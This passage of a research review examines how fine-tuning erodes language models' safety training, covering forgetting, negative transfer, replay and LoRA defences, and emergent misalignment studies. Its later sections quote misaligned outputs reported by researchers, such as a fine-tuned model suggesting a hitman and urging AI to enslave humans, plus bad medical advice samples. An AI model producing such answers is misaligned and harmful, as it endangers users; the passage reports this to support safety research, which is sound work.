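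Guo and colleagues also estimated, layer by layer, how strongly the model favoured starting its response with refusal or compliance. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and became stronger. In another test, copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result is less informative than it sounds because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token.

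Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a broader explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that further training pulls a model back towards the behavior it had after pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, and predicts that further training disturbs what the model learned from small datasets more than what it learned from large ones. Since pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training, the effects of safety training should disappear first. In their experiments, models trained longer on desirable answers initially lost that behavior faster when they were later trained on undesirable ones. The decline slowed as the models approached the pretrained level. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

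Those experiments show that safety training is easy to reverse, but they provide less evidence about the effects of harmless data, because the second round of training directly opposed the first. Also, not every damaged model returns to its pretrained state. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models' average harmlessness scores after narrow fine-tuning usually differed from those of the pretrained model, and that the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated across questions.

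### Does safety go sooner than skill?

A reader of McCloskey and Cohen would expect refusals to weaken if nobody kept training them. It is harder to say whether that reader would expect a model to lose its refusals before its other abilities. Guo and colleagues measured both after fine-tuning on harmless instruction data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%:

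| Model and test | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, complied with harmful requests | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen, complied with harmful requests | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |

Both models lost most of their refusals within 100 examples, while their knowledge declined more slowly. Guo and colleagues call the early loss of general ability mild, which is fair for Qwen but understates the loss for Llama. Llama lost 13.6 points, or about 31% of its lead over guessing. By 5,000 examples, Llama's score was close to chance, so the training was unusually destructive.

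Gentler training gives better evidence that safety is more fragile than general knowledge. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 5,000 examples using LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights frozen, its MMLU score fell by only 3.3 points, but its compliance with harmful requests rose to 44.8%. Qwen's compliance rose by less than two points after the same training, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the model.

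The forgetting literature supports conflicting predictions about whether refusals or general knowledge should be lost first. Networks that learn several tasks in sequence usually remember the latest ones best, and safety training comes after pretraining, so refusals should last longer. Ji and colleagues' argument about the amount of data implies the opposite, but they published it after Qi and colleagues' result.

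Replay provides a better reason to expect fine-tuning to erode safety before other abilities. Ordinary instruction data keeps exercising a model's grammar and general knowledge, so it partly replays pretraining, but it rarely contains refusals. A reader who noticed this in 2022 could have predicted the order, though probably not that 100 examples would be enough to erode safety.

Some of the damage may come from learning a wrong rule rather than forgetting an old one. If every training example answers the user's request, "always answer" and "answer unless the request is harmful" fit the data equally well, so the training is underspecified and the model may learn the first rule. Guo and colleagues found that compliance overtook a surviving signal for refusal, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits forgetting.

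The way researchers score refusals also exaggerates the difference. Suppose a model always uses its most likely opening and can only refuse or comply. If the probability that it opens with a refusal falls from 90% to 40% on every harmful request, its refusal rate drops from 100% to zero. A similar weakening of knowledge would probably change only the multiple-choice answers that were already close.

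### Reasoning data and harmful images

Forgetting alone also doesn't easily explain why some harmless datasets do more damage than others. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on math problems and measured how often they gave harmful answers. On average, the rate rose by about one percentage point after training on simple calculations and by about five points after training on school word problems with worked solutions. The effect ranged from a rise of 14 points in one model to a slight fall in two others.

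As a control, Yan and colleagues kept the same math questions but trained the models only to copy text from them. The harmful-answer rate fell by 0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.27 points for the version with reasoning, so exposure to math questions was not enough to cause the damage. But chat models can already copy text, so this training may have changed their weights less. A control that changed the weights as much as the reasoning training did would be more convincing.

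They also found that the style of reasoning mattered. They had a language model rewrite the worked solutions in two versions, one with shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation of a first guess without checking it, and one without. Training on the solutions with shortcuts raised the harmful-answer rate in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. Training on the solutions without them lowered the rate in five models, but raised it by 29 points in one of the others. The two sets of solutions were about equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference.

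Reasoning can also make a model less safe without any change to its weights. Yan and colleagues tested Qwen models that can write out their reasoning before answering. The 32-billion-weight model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests with this mode off and 23.1% with it on. Forgetting can't explain the increase, because the model hadn't received any new training. In some cases, it seemed to focus on giving a detailed, useful answer and overlook that the request was harmful. This effect is new since the BERT era, because a BERT classifier doesn't reason in text before it chooses a label.

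By contrast, Gulati and Raval (2026) deliberately used harmful data in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They took a Gemma model that accepts both text and images and fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples whose answers made racist assumptions about people in photographs. They then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated images. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average of these scores rose from 1.4 before fine-tuning to 70.7 after. On questions without images it was 41.2, so a text-only test would have missed much of the problem.

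The harmful examples gave the model something new to learn, so forgetting is at most part of the explanation. Further fine-tuning on harmless answers reduced the damage but didn't remove all of it. If the model had only forgotten its safety training, we might have expected retraining on similar material to work better.

### Predicting how much a model will forget

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, used the Fisher information, *F*, to predict how much safety a model would lose. They estimated *F* from 100 safe answers and computed an overlap score, Δᵀ*F*Δ, where Δ is the list of changes fine-tuning made to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes nearly the same quantity, but this score also accounts for how changes to different weights combine. In the example with *a* and *b*, equal and opposite changes would add nothing to the score,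 because they leave the old answer intact.

Their theory also offers a possible explanation for why safety can disappear suddenly even if fine-tuning starts out in a harmless direction. Because the new task's loss surface is curved, the direction of training changes and can turn towards weights that matter for safety. Under their assumptions, the distance moved in those sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Early damage therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. At exactly that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. They tested other parts of the theory experimentally, but not this growth rate.

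Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. For the Qwen model, full fine-tuning on 100 school math problems raised the score from 1.24 to 3.42, and training on chat summaries raised it to 2.15. For the Llama model, the same datasets raised it less, from 1.11 to 1.38 and 1.77 respectively. They write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama runs with LoRA scored 1.10, slightly below the starting point.

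With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it missed a set of 100 ordinary-looking examples that raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing their version requires the weight changes from a finished training run, so a developer can use it before release but not before training.

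Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a simpler general predictor of forgetting in the model's output. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on math, science questions and software tool use. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, and others used reinforcement learning with a reward only for success. When both methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

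The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the starting model. The researchers measured this with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are the same. To test the predictor thoroughly, they trained a small network to recognize digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The Fisher-weighted size of the weight changes, which is close to what elastic weight consolidation controls, explained only 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

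Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model can give two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.3. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer would ideally eliminate the wrong one and keep the ratio between the correct ones, giving them probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.14. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use the rarer correct answer would ideally raise its probability to 1. Both models would then always be right, but the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old would be 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised fine-tuning.

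Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. A version of reinforcement learning that learned only from correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full version, so penalizing mistakes wasn't the reason models forgot less. They also worked out which labels in the digit task would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence. Models trained on those labels with supervised learning forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning.

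This work extends the forgetting literature, building explicitly on McCloskey and Cohen and on Kirkpatrick and colleagues. It measured general abilities, such as knowledge and programming, but not refusals. A fine-tuned model could stay close to the original on math problems and still answer harmful requests very differently.

### How the old remedies compare with current defenses

**Elastic weight consolidation** seems to help only modestly with safety. Alssum and colleagues compared it with five other methods from the forgetting literature while fine-tuning safety-trained models on school math, film reviews and code. These methods preserved safety better than ordinary fine-tuning, but a form of replay did best. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model complied with 40.2% of harmful requests with elastic weight consolidation,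 compared with 44.2% at baseline. The paper calls this a worsening, although the compliance rate fell slightly.

One possible reason is that elastic weight consolidation relies on Fisher information measured before fine-tuning, which could underestimate how important the last layer's weights become. In Guo and colleagues' measurements, extra safety training lowered the model's Fisher information for refusals by about a factor of 100 across most layers, presumably because the model was already nearly certain to refuse. Fine-tuning on harmless data then raised it again in the last layer, by a factor of 11.

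**Replay** works better but can make a model refuse too much. In the version that worked best for Alssum and colleagues, the developer stores old prompts with the safe model's scores for each possible next token, and fine-tuning penalizes any change in those scores. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared this with ordinary replay, which trains the model again on written answers. They fine-tuned models on three tasks in a row, adding the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 training examples. About a third of the safety examples were harmless requests with helpful answers.

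For a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, ordinary replay left compliance with harmful requests 51.1 percentage points below the starting model's, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous by 53.4 points. Matching the old scores lowered harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised needless refusals by 5.1. This difference makes sense because matching preserves the starting model's behavior, including its mistakes, while written refusals can make the model stricter than it was at the start. Accuracy on the three new tasks was similar with both methods, so a developer who checked only those tasks wouldn't notice the needless refusals.

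Ouyang and colleagues had already used replay in the opposite direction, mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning so that their chat model wouldn't lose older language skills.

Replay also works after a model has forgotten its safety training. Guo and colleagues found that after a model had trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to stop it complying with any of their harmful requests, and 50 were enough after 5,000 harmless examples. Work by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in 1987 gave reason to expect such a quick recovery, because it showed that a network could recover a whole set of old associations when retrained on only a few of them. Guo and colleagues' repaired models did about as well as before on most knowledge tests, but those tests don't measure whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

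Limiting how much the model can change delays forgetting. After 100 examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests when fine-tuned with LoRA, compared with 75.4% after full fine-tuning. With more data, the LoRA figure rose to 44.8%. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a more targeted limit that discourages changes to the first few tokens of an answer. In their tests, it preserved refusals better than ordinary fine-tuning. It relies on a property of chat models that BERT-era researchers had no reason to look for.

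**Filtering the data** is less like the older remedies, because it removes harmful lessons before training instead of protecting what the model already knows. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that would push a model in the same direction as training on unsafe answers. They removed the worst 20% from a public set of about 939,000. Compared with training on the full set, this reduced the success of an automated attack by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' other abilities. The removed examples included arithmetic stories and records of software tools failing, which a filter for harmful content would probably have kept.

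Filtering may not be enough if almost any fine-tuning can disturb refusals. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety, the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples still complied with 54.6% of harmful requests, compared with 63.4% for 100 random examples. A second selection method did slightly worse than random selection, at 70.6%.

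## Earlier training that harms later learning

Earlier training can make a model worse at learning something later, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. This differs from forgetting, in which new training damages an ability the model already had.

### What counts as negative transfer

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, describe it as a case in which data or knowledge from one area makes learning in another area worse. This leaves open what to compare with. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, give a stricter definition, in which only the data changes. For a source task with data *S* and a target task with data *T*,

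negative transfer gap = (target loss after training on *S* and *T*) − (target loss after training on *T* alone)

Transfer is negative if the gap is above zero, but the training method has to be the same in both cases. If researchers compared their two-stage model with the best existing model for the target task, a positive gap might only mean that the other model used a better method.

Negative transfer occurs when learning task A first makes a model worse at task B, for example when it scores 75% on B instead of the 80% it would get by learning B directly. Forgetting occurs when learning B lowers the model's score on A, for example from 90% to 60%. Either can happen without the other. Researchers can measure forgetting by testing one model on A before and after it learns B, but to measure negative transfer they need to train a second model on B alone.

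Forgetting can also cause negative transfer when BERT is trained on an extra task between pretraining and the target task. The extra task may erase some of what BERT learned in pretraining, and BERT may then learn the target task less well.

The gap also depends on the amount of target data. Wang, Dai and colleagues point out that with no labelled target data, the model trained on *T* alone is usually little better than guessing, so almost any source task looks helpful. But with plenty of target data, even a slightly different source task can hurt.

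### One extra task before the target

Phang and colleagues found that an extra training stage made failed BERT runs rarer, but they had also hoped that it would raise scores. They tried four extra tasks on three pretrained models: BERT, OpenAI's first GPT model and an older network called ELMo. Two of the tasks were natural language inference and one was recognizing duplicate questions. For the fourth, the model had to tell real sentences from ones in which the researchers had swapped a few pairs of words. These are the average GLUE development scores:

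| Extra task | BERT | GPT | ELMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.8 | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 82.4 | 76.7 | 66.4 |
| SNLI (inference) | 81.4 | 76.0 | 66.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 80.9 | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Real or scrambled sentences | 77.4 | 76.6 | 66.9 |

The scrambled-sentence task was the best of the four for ELMo and the only one that lowered BERT's average. It was inspired by research on CoLA, the grammaticality task, yet training on it cut BERT's CoLA score from 62.1 to 52.4. When Phang and colleagues limited the target data to 1,000 examples, training on scrambled sentences first lowered BERT's MultiNLI accuracy from 69.7% to 35.3%, about the same as guessing. The 35.3% was the best of 20 restarts, so a few unlucky seeds can't explain the drop.

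Phang and colleagues raised BERT's GLUE test score from 80.4 to 81.8 by choosing the best option for each target task, including skipping the extra training stage. Accuracy on RTE, a small inference task, rose from 70.1% to 80.1%, which contributed about 1.1 of the 1.4 points because GLUE averages nine tasks.

A broader study soon made the method look less promising. In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) tested 14 extra tasks, one at a time, on the smaller BERT model. Without any extra task, the model averaged 78.8 on GLUE. Only three tasks raised the average: MultiNLI (79.6), sentence similarity (79.4) and duplicate questions (79.1). Six lowered it by more than a point. Translation lowered it most, to 73.9 for German and 74.3 for Russian.

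The losses are better established than the gains. Wang, Hula and colleagues ran each setup once and estimated that BERT's average score varies with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Even the 0.8-point gain from MultiNLI could be due to chance, while chance is very unlikely to explain the drop of almost five points after training on translation.

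The researchers suspected that BERT had forgotten some of its pretraining while learning to translate. Two results fit this explanation: more training data for text-generating tasks such as translation made the final scores worse, and translation did much less harm to ELMo, whose pretrained weights they had frozen. ELMo averaged 71.2 without an extra task, 72.1 after training on German translation and 70.4 after Russian. But ELMo also differs from BERT in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting.

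### The 110 combinations

In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) studied which extra tasks help a model learn a later target task, and why. They paired 11 extra tasks with 10 target tasks, trained RoBERTa-large on each pair in order, and averaged the scores from three restarts. In 62 of the 110 pairs, the extra task lowered the target score.

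That count makes the method look a little worse than it is. All 11 pairs for one target task were negative, but RoBERTa already scored 99.1 on it, so there was almost no room to improve. The averages also include failed runs, which were more common after certain extra tasks. With three restarts, one failure can turn a small gain into a large loss.

Still, the differences between extra tasks were large. Cosmos QA, which asks commonsense questions about short passages, raised target scores by 2.6 points on average, while a grammatical tagging task lowered them by 9.9. Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that tasks requiring complex reasoning tend to work best, but SocialIQA was an exception. It asks commonsense questions about social situations, much like Cosmos QA, yet it lowered scores by 7.9 points. Identifying duplicate questions, one of the three tasks that had seemed to help BERT,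 lowered RoBERTa's scores by 7.1.

They also fine-tuned each model on 25 diagnostic tasks that test narrower language skills. Models that did badly on the target tasks also tended to do badly at detecting altered sentences, the diagnostic skill closest to RoBERTa's pretraining. This again suggests forgetting, though it is only a correlation.

*Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works* (Chang and Lu, 2021) soon undercut the reasoning explanation. Models first trained to tell real text from text generated by GPT-2, a task that requires no obvious reasoning, did better on a variety of target tasks.

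### Predicting which tasks help

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to predict transfer without fully explaining it. *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* covers 33 tasks and more than 3,000 combinations of tasks and dataset sizes. They found that transfer could help even between tasks that seem unrelated. For example, learning to label parts of speech greatly improved a BERT model's reading comprehension when it had few reading examples to train on. Their summary figures are more encouraging than those of Pruksachatkun and colleagues, partly because Vu, Wang and colleagues reported the gain from the best source task for each target.

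No single factor, such as dataset size or similar subject matter, predicted the gains in every setting. So Vu and colleagues made a fingerprint of each task by fine-tuning BERT on it and calculating the Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses to find important weights. Tasks that rely on the same weights have similar fingerprints. They combined this fingerprint with a simpler one based on the text itself to rank the 32 possible source tasks for each target.

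For classification tasks with full training data, the best source task came 5.6th on average in this ranking, compared with 8.5th in a ranking by task size alone and 16.5th in a random order. With only 1,000 examples of each task, its average position was 11.4th, which is not much better than chance.

In *What to Pre-Train on?*, Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) got more useful predictions of which earlier task would help. They tested 462 pairs of tasks on the smaller RoBERTa model, with at most 1,000 examples of the target task. Training on the first task helped the model learn the second in 53% of the pairs and hurt in 44%. Their best methods for choosing the first task needed only the text of the two datasets. Trying the three highest-ranked tasks and keeping the best gave a result within about 1% of the best available, on average.

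But some individual results would have been very hard to foresee. MultiNLI and SNLI are both inference datasets. Training RoBERTa on MultiNLI first barely changed its score for finding names of people and places, from 85.7 to 85.6, while training it on SNLI first lowered the score to 32.3.

Poth and colleagues suggest forgetting as a possible cause of such losses. They froze RoBERTa's pretrained weights and trained only small added layers, so any forgetting did not come from overwriting those weights. The added layers may instead have learned something on SNLI that made the pretrained knowledge hard to use. Some of the five restarts behind each score may also have failed.

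### When more tasks are safer than a few

Instead of choosing one extra task, Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Muppet*, trained models on about 50 datasets at once, with 4.8 million labelled examples in total, before fine-tuning on each target task. This raised the smaller RoBERTa model's RTE score from 78.7% to 87.8%. But BART, a model that can also generate text, fell from 84.1% to 75.9% on a commonsense task.

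To test how the number of tasks mattered, they trained versions of RoBERTa on 10 to 40 datasets and fine-tuned each on five target tasks. With fewer than about 15 datasets, the extra stage lowered scores on most of the targets. Scores rose steadily after a turning point, which fell between 10 and 25 datasets depending on the target. RTE was an exception and improved throughout.

The early losses are surprising because the first 10 datasets included all five targets, so the models had already practised the task they were about to learn. One possible explanation is that training on a few tasks changes the weights in narrow ways, while training on many favors changes that are useful in general. The experiment can't settle this because each larger collection contained all the smaller ones, so the improvement may have come from particular datasets added later.

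Supervised fine-tuning for chat models now looks more like this than like training on a single extra task. The IBM models described earlier used almost as many examples at that stage as Aghajanyan and colleagues did. That may be one reason developers now rarely worry about picking the wrong intermediate task.

### The alignment tax

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses when developers train it to follow instructions and behave well. Ouyang and colleagues saw this in their chat models, which did worse than the original GPT-3 on several public tests, including question answering and French-to-English translation. They worried that people would prefer unaligned models if aligned ones were less capable.

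This is forgetting, because the new training weakened abilities GPT-3 already had. To test whether safety training also causes negative transfer, researchers would have to fine-tune the original model and the safety-trained one on the same new task and compare the results. Ouyang and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

Older work on forgetting gave good reason to expect both the alignment tax and that replaying earlier training data would reduce it. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the lost ability by replaying pretraining text. This worked better than a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, although the chat model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests.

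### Pretraining for too long

Negative transfer can also come from pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction training, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard tests.

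They explain this by a growing sensitivity to change: the same small adjustment to the weights does more damage as pretraining continues. Suppose model A scores 60 before fine-tuning and model B, with more pretraining, scores 61. Fine-tuning moves both models' weights by the same distance, which lowers A's score by one point and B's by three. Leaving aside whatever both gain from the new training, A ends up at 59 and B at 58, even though B started higher.

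This doesn't quite fit the strict definition, which compares a model trained on the source data with one that wasn't. Both versions of OLMo are surely far better than a model with no pretraining. Only the last 0.7 trillion tokens did harm, and they seem to have done it partly by making the model more prone to forgetting.

The effect and its proposed cause are both new. BERT-era transfer studies would have led researchers to expect the opposite, since Wang, Hula and colleagues concluded that more language-model pretraining was the most straightforward way to improve results. The one hint that pretraining could hurt was that replacing BERT's top layers with random weights sometimes improved fine-tuning. But that experiment didn't vary the length of pretraining, so nobody could have used it to predict when extra text would start to hurt.

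### Pretraining text about AI

The overtraining result shows that the amount of pretraining text matters, but its content can matter too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about AI behaving badly made the models misbehave noticeably more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

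If bad behavior counts as the target loss, the documents about badly behaved AI in Tice and colleagues' experiment caused negative transfer and the others caused positive transfer. The experiment can show this because it compares models with and without the added text. But the cause is quite different from anything in the transfer studies. Translation seems to have hurt BERT by disturbing skills that later tasks needed, whereas Tice and colleagues' models learned what AI systems are like and behaved accordingly.

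BERT-era researchers knew that pretraining leaves associations in a model, such as the links between occupations and gender that D'Amour and colleagues measured. They might therefore have expected text about AI to affect what a model writes about AI. They had less reason to expect the model to apply those descriptions to its own conduct, and they could not have observed this in a BERT classifier, so this finding is also new.

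### Good advice in the wrong context

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can cause bad behavior even when every training example is appropriate. In one experiment, they trained chat models on 1,000 examples about preserving and sharing data where that is good practice, as in scientific research. Then they asked the models about situations where privacy matters, such as what to do with the personal data of an app's users. In another experiment, they trained models on examples of selecting animals by sex and tested them for fairness between men and women. In a third, they trained models on factual accounts of dangerous acts and tested their advice on physical safety.

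A judge model scored the answers of four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of misaligned answers among the four:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The damage was mostly confined to the matching subject. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Some side effects were beneficial. For example, one Llama model's rate of unsafe physical advice fell from 20.9% to 10.4% after training on the data-sharing examples.

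These rates come from conditions that favor the effect. Bakman and colleagues wrote test questions that resembled the training examples, then revised them to make good answers harder. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates but left them well above the starting level. The researchers also report the effect in an existing public dataset of instructions, so it isn't limited to data designed to produce it.

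Training on one subject harmed performance on another, as in negative transfer, but this case is closer to forgetting because the models had already learned to handle privacy questions and no later learning stage followed. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the result, though, because mixing in general safety examples, up to four times as many as the training examples, didn't reliably help, while adding good answers about privacy did.

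That pattern looks most like HANS and the invented letters about Mondays. If every training example recommends keeping data, the rule "always keep data" fits them as well as "keep data when nobody's privacy is at stake". Adding examples in which the two rules conflict removes the problem, as it did for BERT. In their introduction, Bakman and colleagues relate their result to emergent misalignment and forgetting, but don't mention the older work on shortcuts. Their result extends the work on accidental cues and underspecification, because the model carries a recommendation into a subject where it becomes harmful. It is only loosely related to negative transfer.

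### Predicting the side effects

The transfer studies found that side effects between tasks are common and hard to explain. We should therefore expect surprises from any multistage training, but we couldn't have predicted overtraining or the influence of text about AI in particular from these findings. The older prediction methods may be more useful than the older explanations.

Poth and colleagues' best methods compared datasets by how a model represents their text internally. Bakman and colleagues trace context confusion to the same kind of similarity. Before fine-tuning, their models represented questions about research data and questions about app users' data similarly, so training shifted both in similar directions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used internal representations to predict the effects of training on harmful examples. A model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning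 predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards.

Safety researchers face a harder version of the problem. Vu and colleagues and Poth and colleagues started with a known target and ranked a few dozen candidate source tasks. The developer of a chat model starts with the training data and has to work out which of the model's many other behaviors will change. A similarity score could show that data-management examples are close to privacy questions, but only if someone had thought to include those questions in the comparison.

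## Emergent misalignment and the dispute over its novelty

Side effects are hardest to predict when they appear on subjects that seem unrelated to the training data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known example. Chat models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give hostile answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers had named this emergent misalignment in a February 2025 preprint, eleven months before the article appeared in *Nature*.

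### Hostile answers after training on insecure code

The training set had 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy. The answers contained no comments or explanations, and Betley and colleagues removed any mention of security from the data, so the flaws were not labeled.

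After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. To look for wider effects, the researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers excluded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. In one example, the model suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman. In another, it recommended that AI enslave humans.

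The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues had selected those eight, so they also tested 48 others that they had preregistered, or fixed in advance. Misaligned answers were less common on these. For every model except GPT-4o the rate was about 3% or less, according to a referee's report in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article. Betley and colleagues replied with results for a newer model, GPT-4.1, which gave many more misaligned answers to the 48 questions than GPT-4o had. They also argued that the exact rate matters less than the fact that a model sometimes tells users to kill themselves.

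The effect also varied greatly between models. On the eight questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini gave almost no misaligned answers, while GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time. Betley and colleagues chose the word "emergent" because machine-learning researchers use it for abilities that appear only in larger models. The word fits less well now, because Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found the effect in every model they fine-tuned for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the smallest of which had half a billion weights. Larger models still tended to show more of it, except in the Gemma family.

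Turner and colleagues wanted a clearer example to study. An open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the insecure code, gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. They replaced the code with three datasets that paired ordinary questions with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. In one medical example, a parent asks what to do after a child swallows a cleaning product, and the answer recommends vinegar if the product was bleach. Models trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and their answers were almost always coherent.

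### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues ran three controls, including one with models trained on secure code. Those models didn't become hostile, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In another control, "jailbroken" models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but showed no comparable hostility. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Losing refusals and becoming hostile are therefore at least partly separate.

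The third and most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it in every prompt, for example to teach a computer security class. Models trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. Since the code was identical, neither its flaws nor its vocabulary could have caused the effect alone. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the data implies, because supplying insecure code looks malicious only when the user hasn't asked for it.

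One referee proposed a less psychological reading, in which the educational requests are just strong cues that the setting is harmless. The older idea of underspecification makes this plausible. If every prompt asks for insecure code, "do what the user asks" already fits the data, and the model hardly has to change. If the prompts don't ask for it, the model has to learn a new rule, and "harm the user" is one that would fit. The model must still distinguish helping a user from harming one, but it doesn't have to judge motives.

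Betley and colleagues got a similar result from data with neither code nor advice. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the data. The resulting 14,927 examples often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Training on them produced misaligned answers, especially when the test questions were formatted like the training data. Sequences that GPT-4o generated with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, had almost no effect.

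The numbers experiment is weaker evidence about implied intent than the experiment with educational requests, because the model may have become misaligned without picking up the meaning of 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences written by a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment even after researchers filter out numbers with bad associations.

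Format mattered for the code as well. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, all the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers, including some that had seemed unaffected. Li and colleagues used similarity to the training data to predict which prompts would draw malicious answers. They took 822 real chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how close each was to the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and malice of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Predictions for single prompts would be less accurate, because each data point averages up to 20 prompts and the figures come from the layer that worked best. In a separate experiment, they changed the format of three training sets but kept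 the content, such as by rewriting medical advice as code. This reduced misalignment by about half on average.

### Erosion of safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the hostile answers might be old behavior that safety training had suppressed. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues for this by comparing three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the pretrained model, the chat model made from it, and the chat model after training on insecure code.

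Giordani measured the probability that each version gave to a harmful answer about wanting to kill dangerous people. It was low in the chat model and much higher in the pretrained and insecure-code models, which had similar probabilities. Internally, the insecure-code model resembled the chat model in its early layers and moved towards the pretrained model in later ones. Giordani also examined how chat training had changed the pretrained model's activations. One of the main changes in its response to insecure code was very similar to the largest change in its response to toxic text. If the same internal change discourages both, fine-tuning on insecure code could also weaken that change in conversation.

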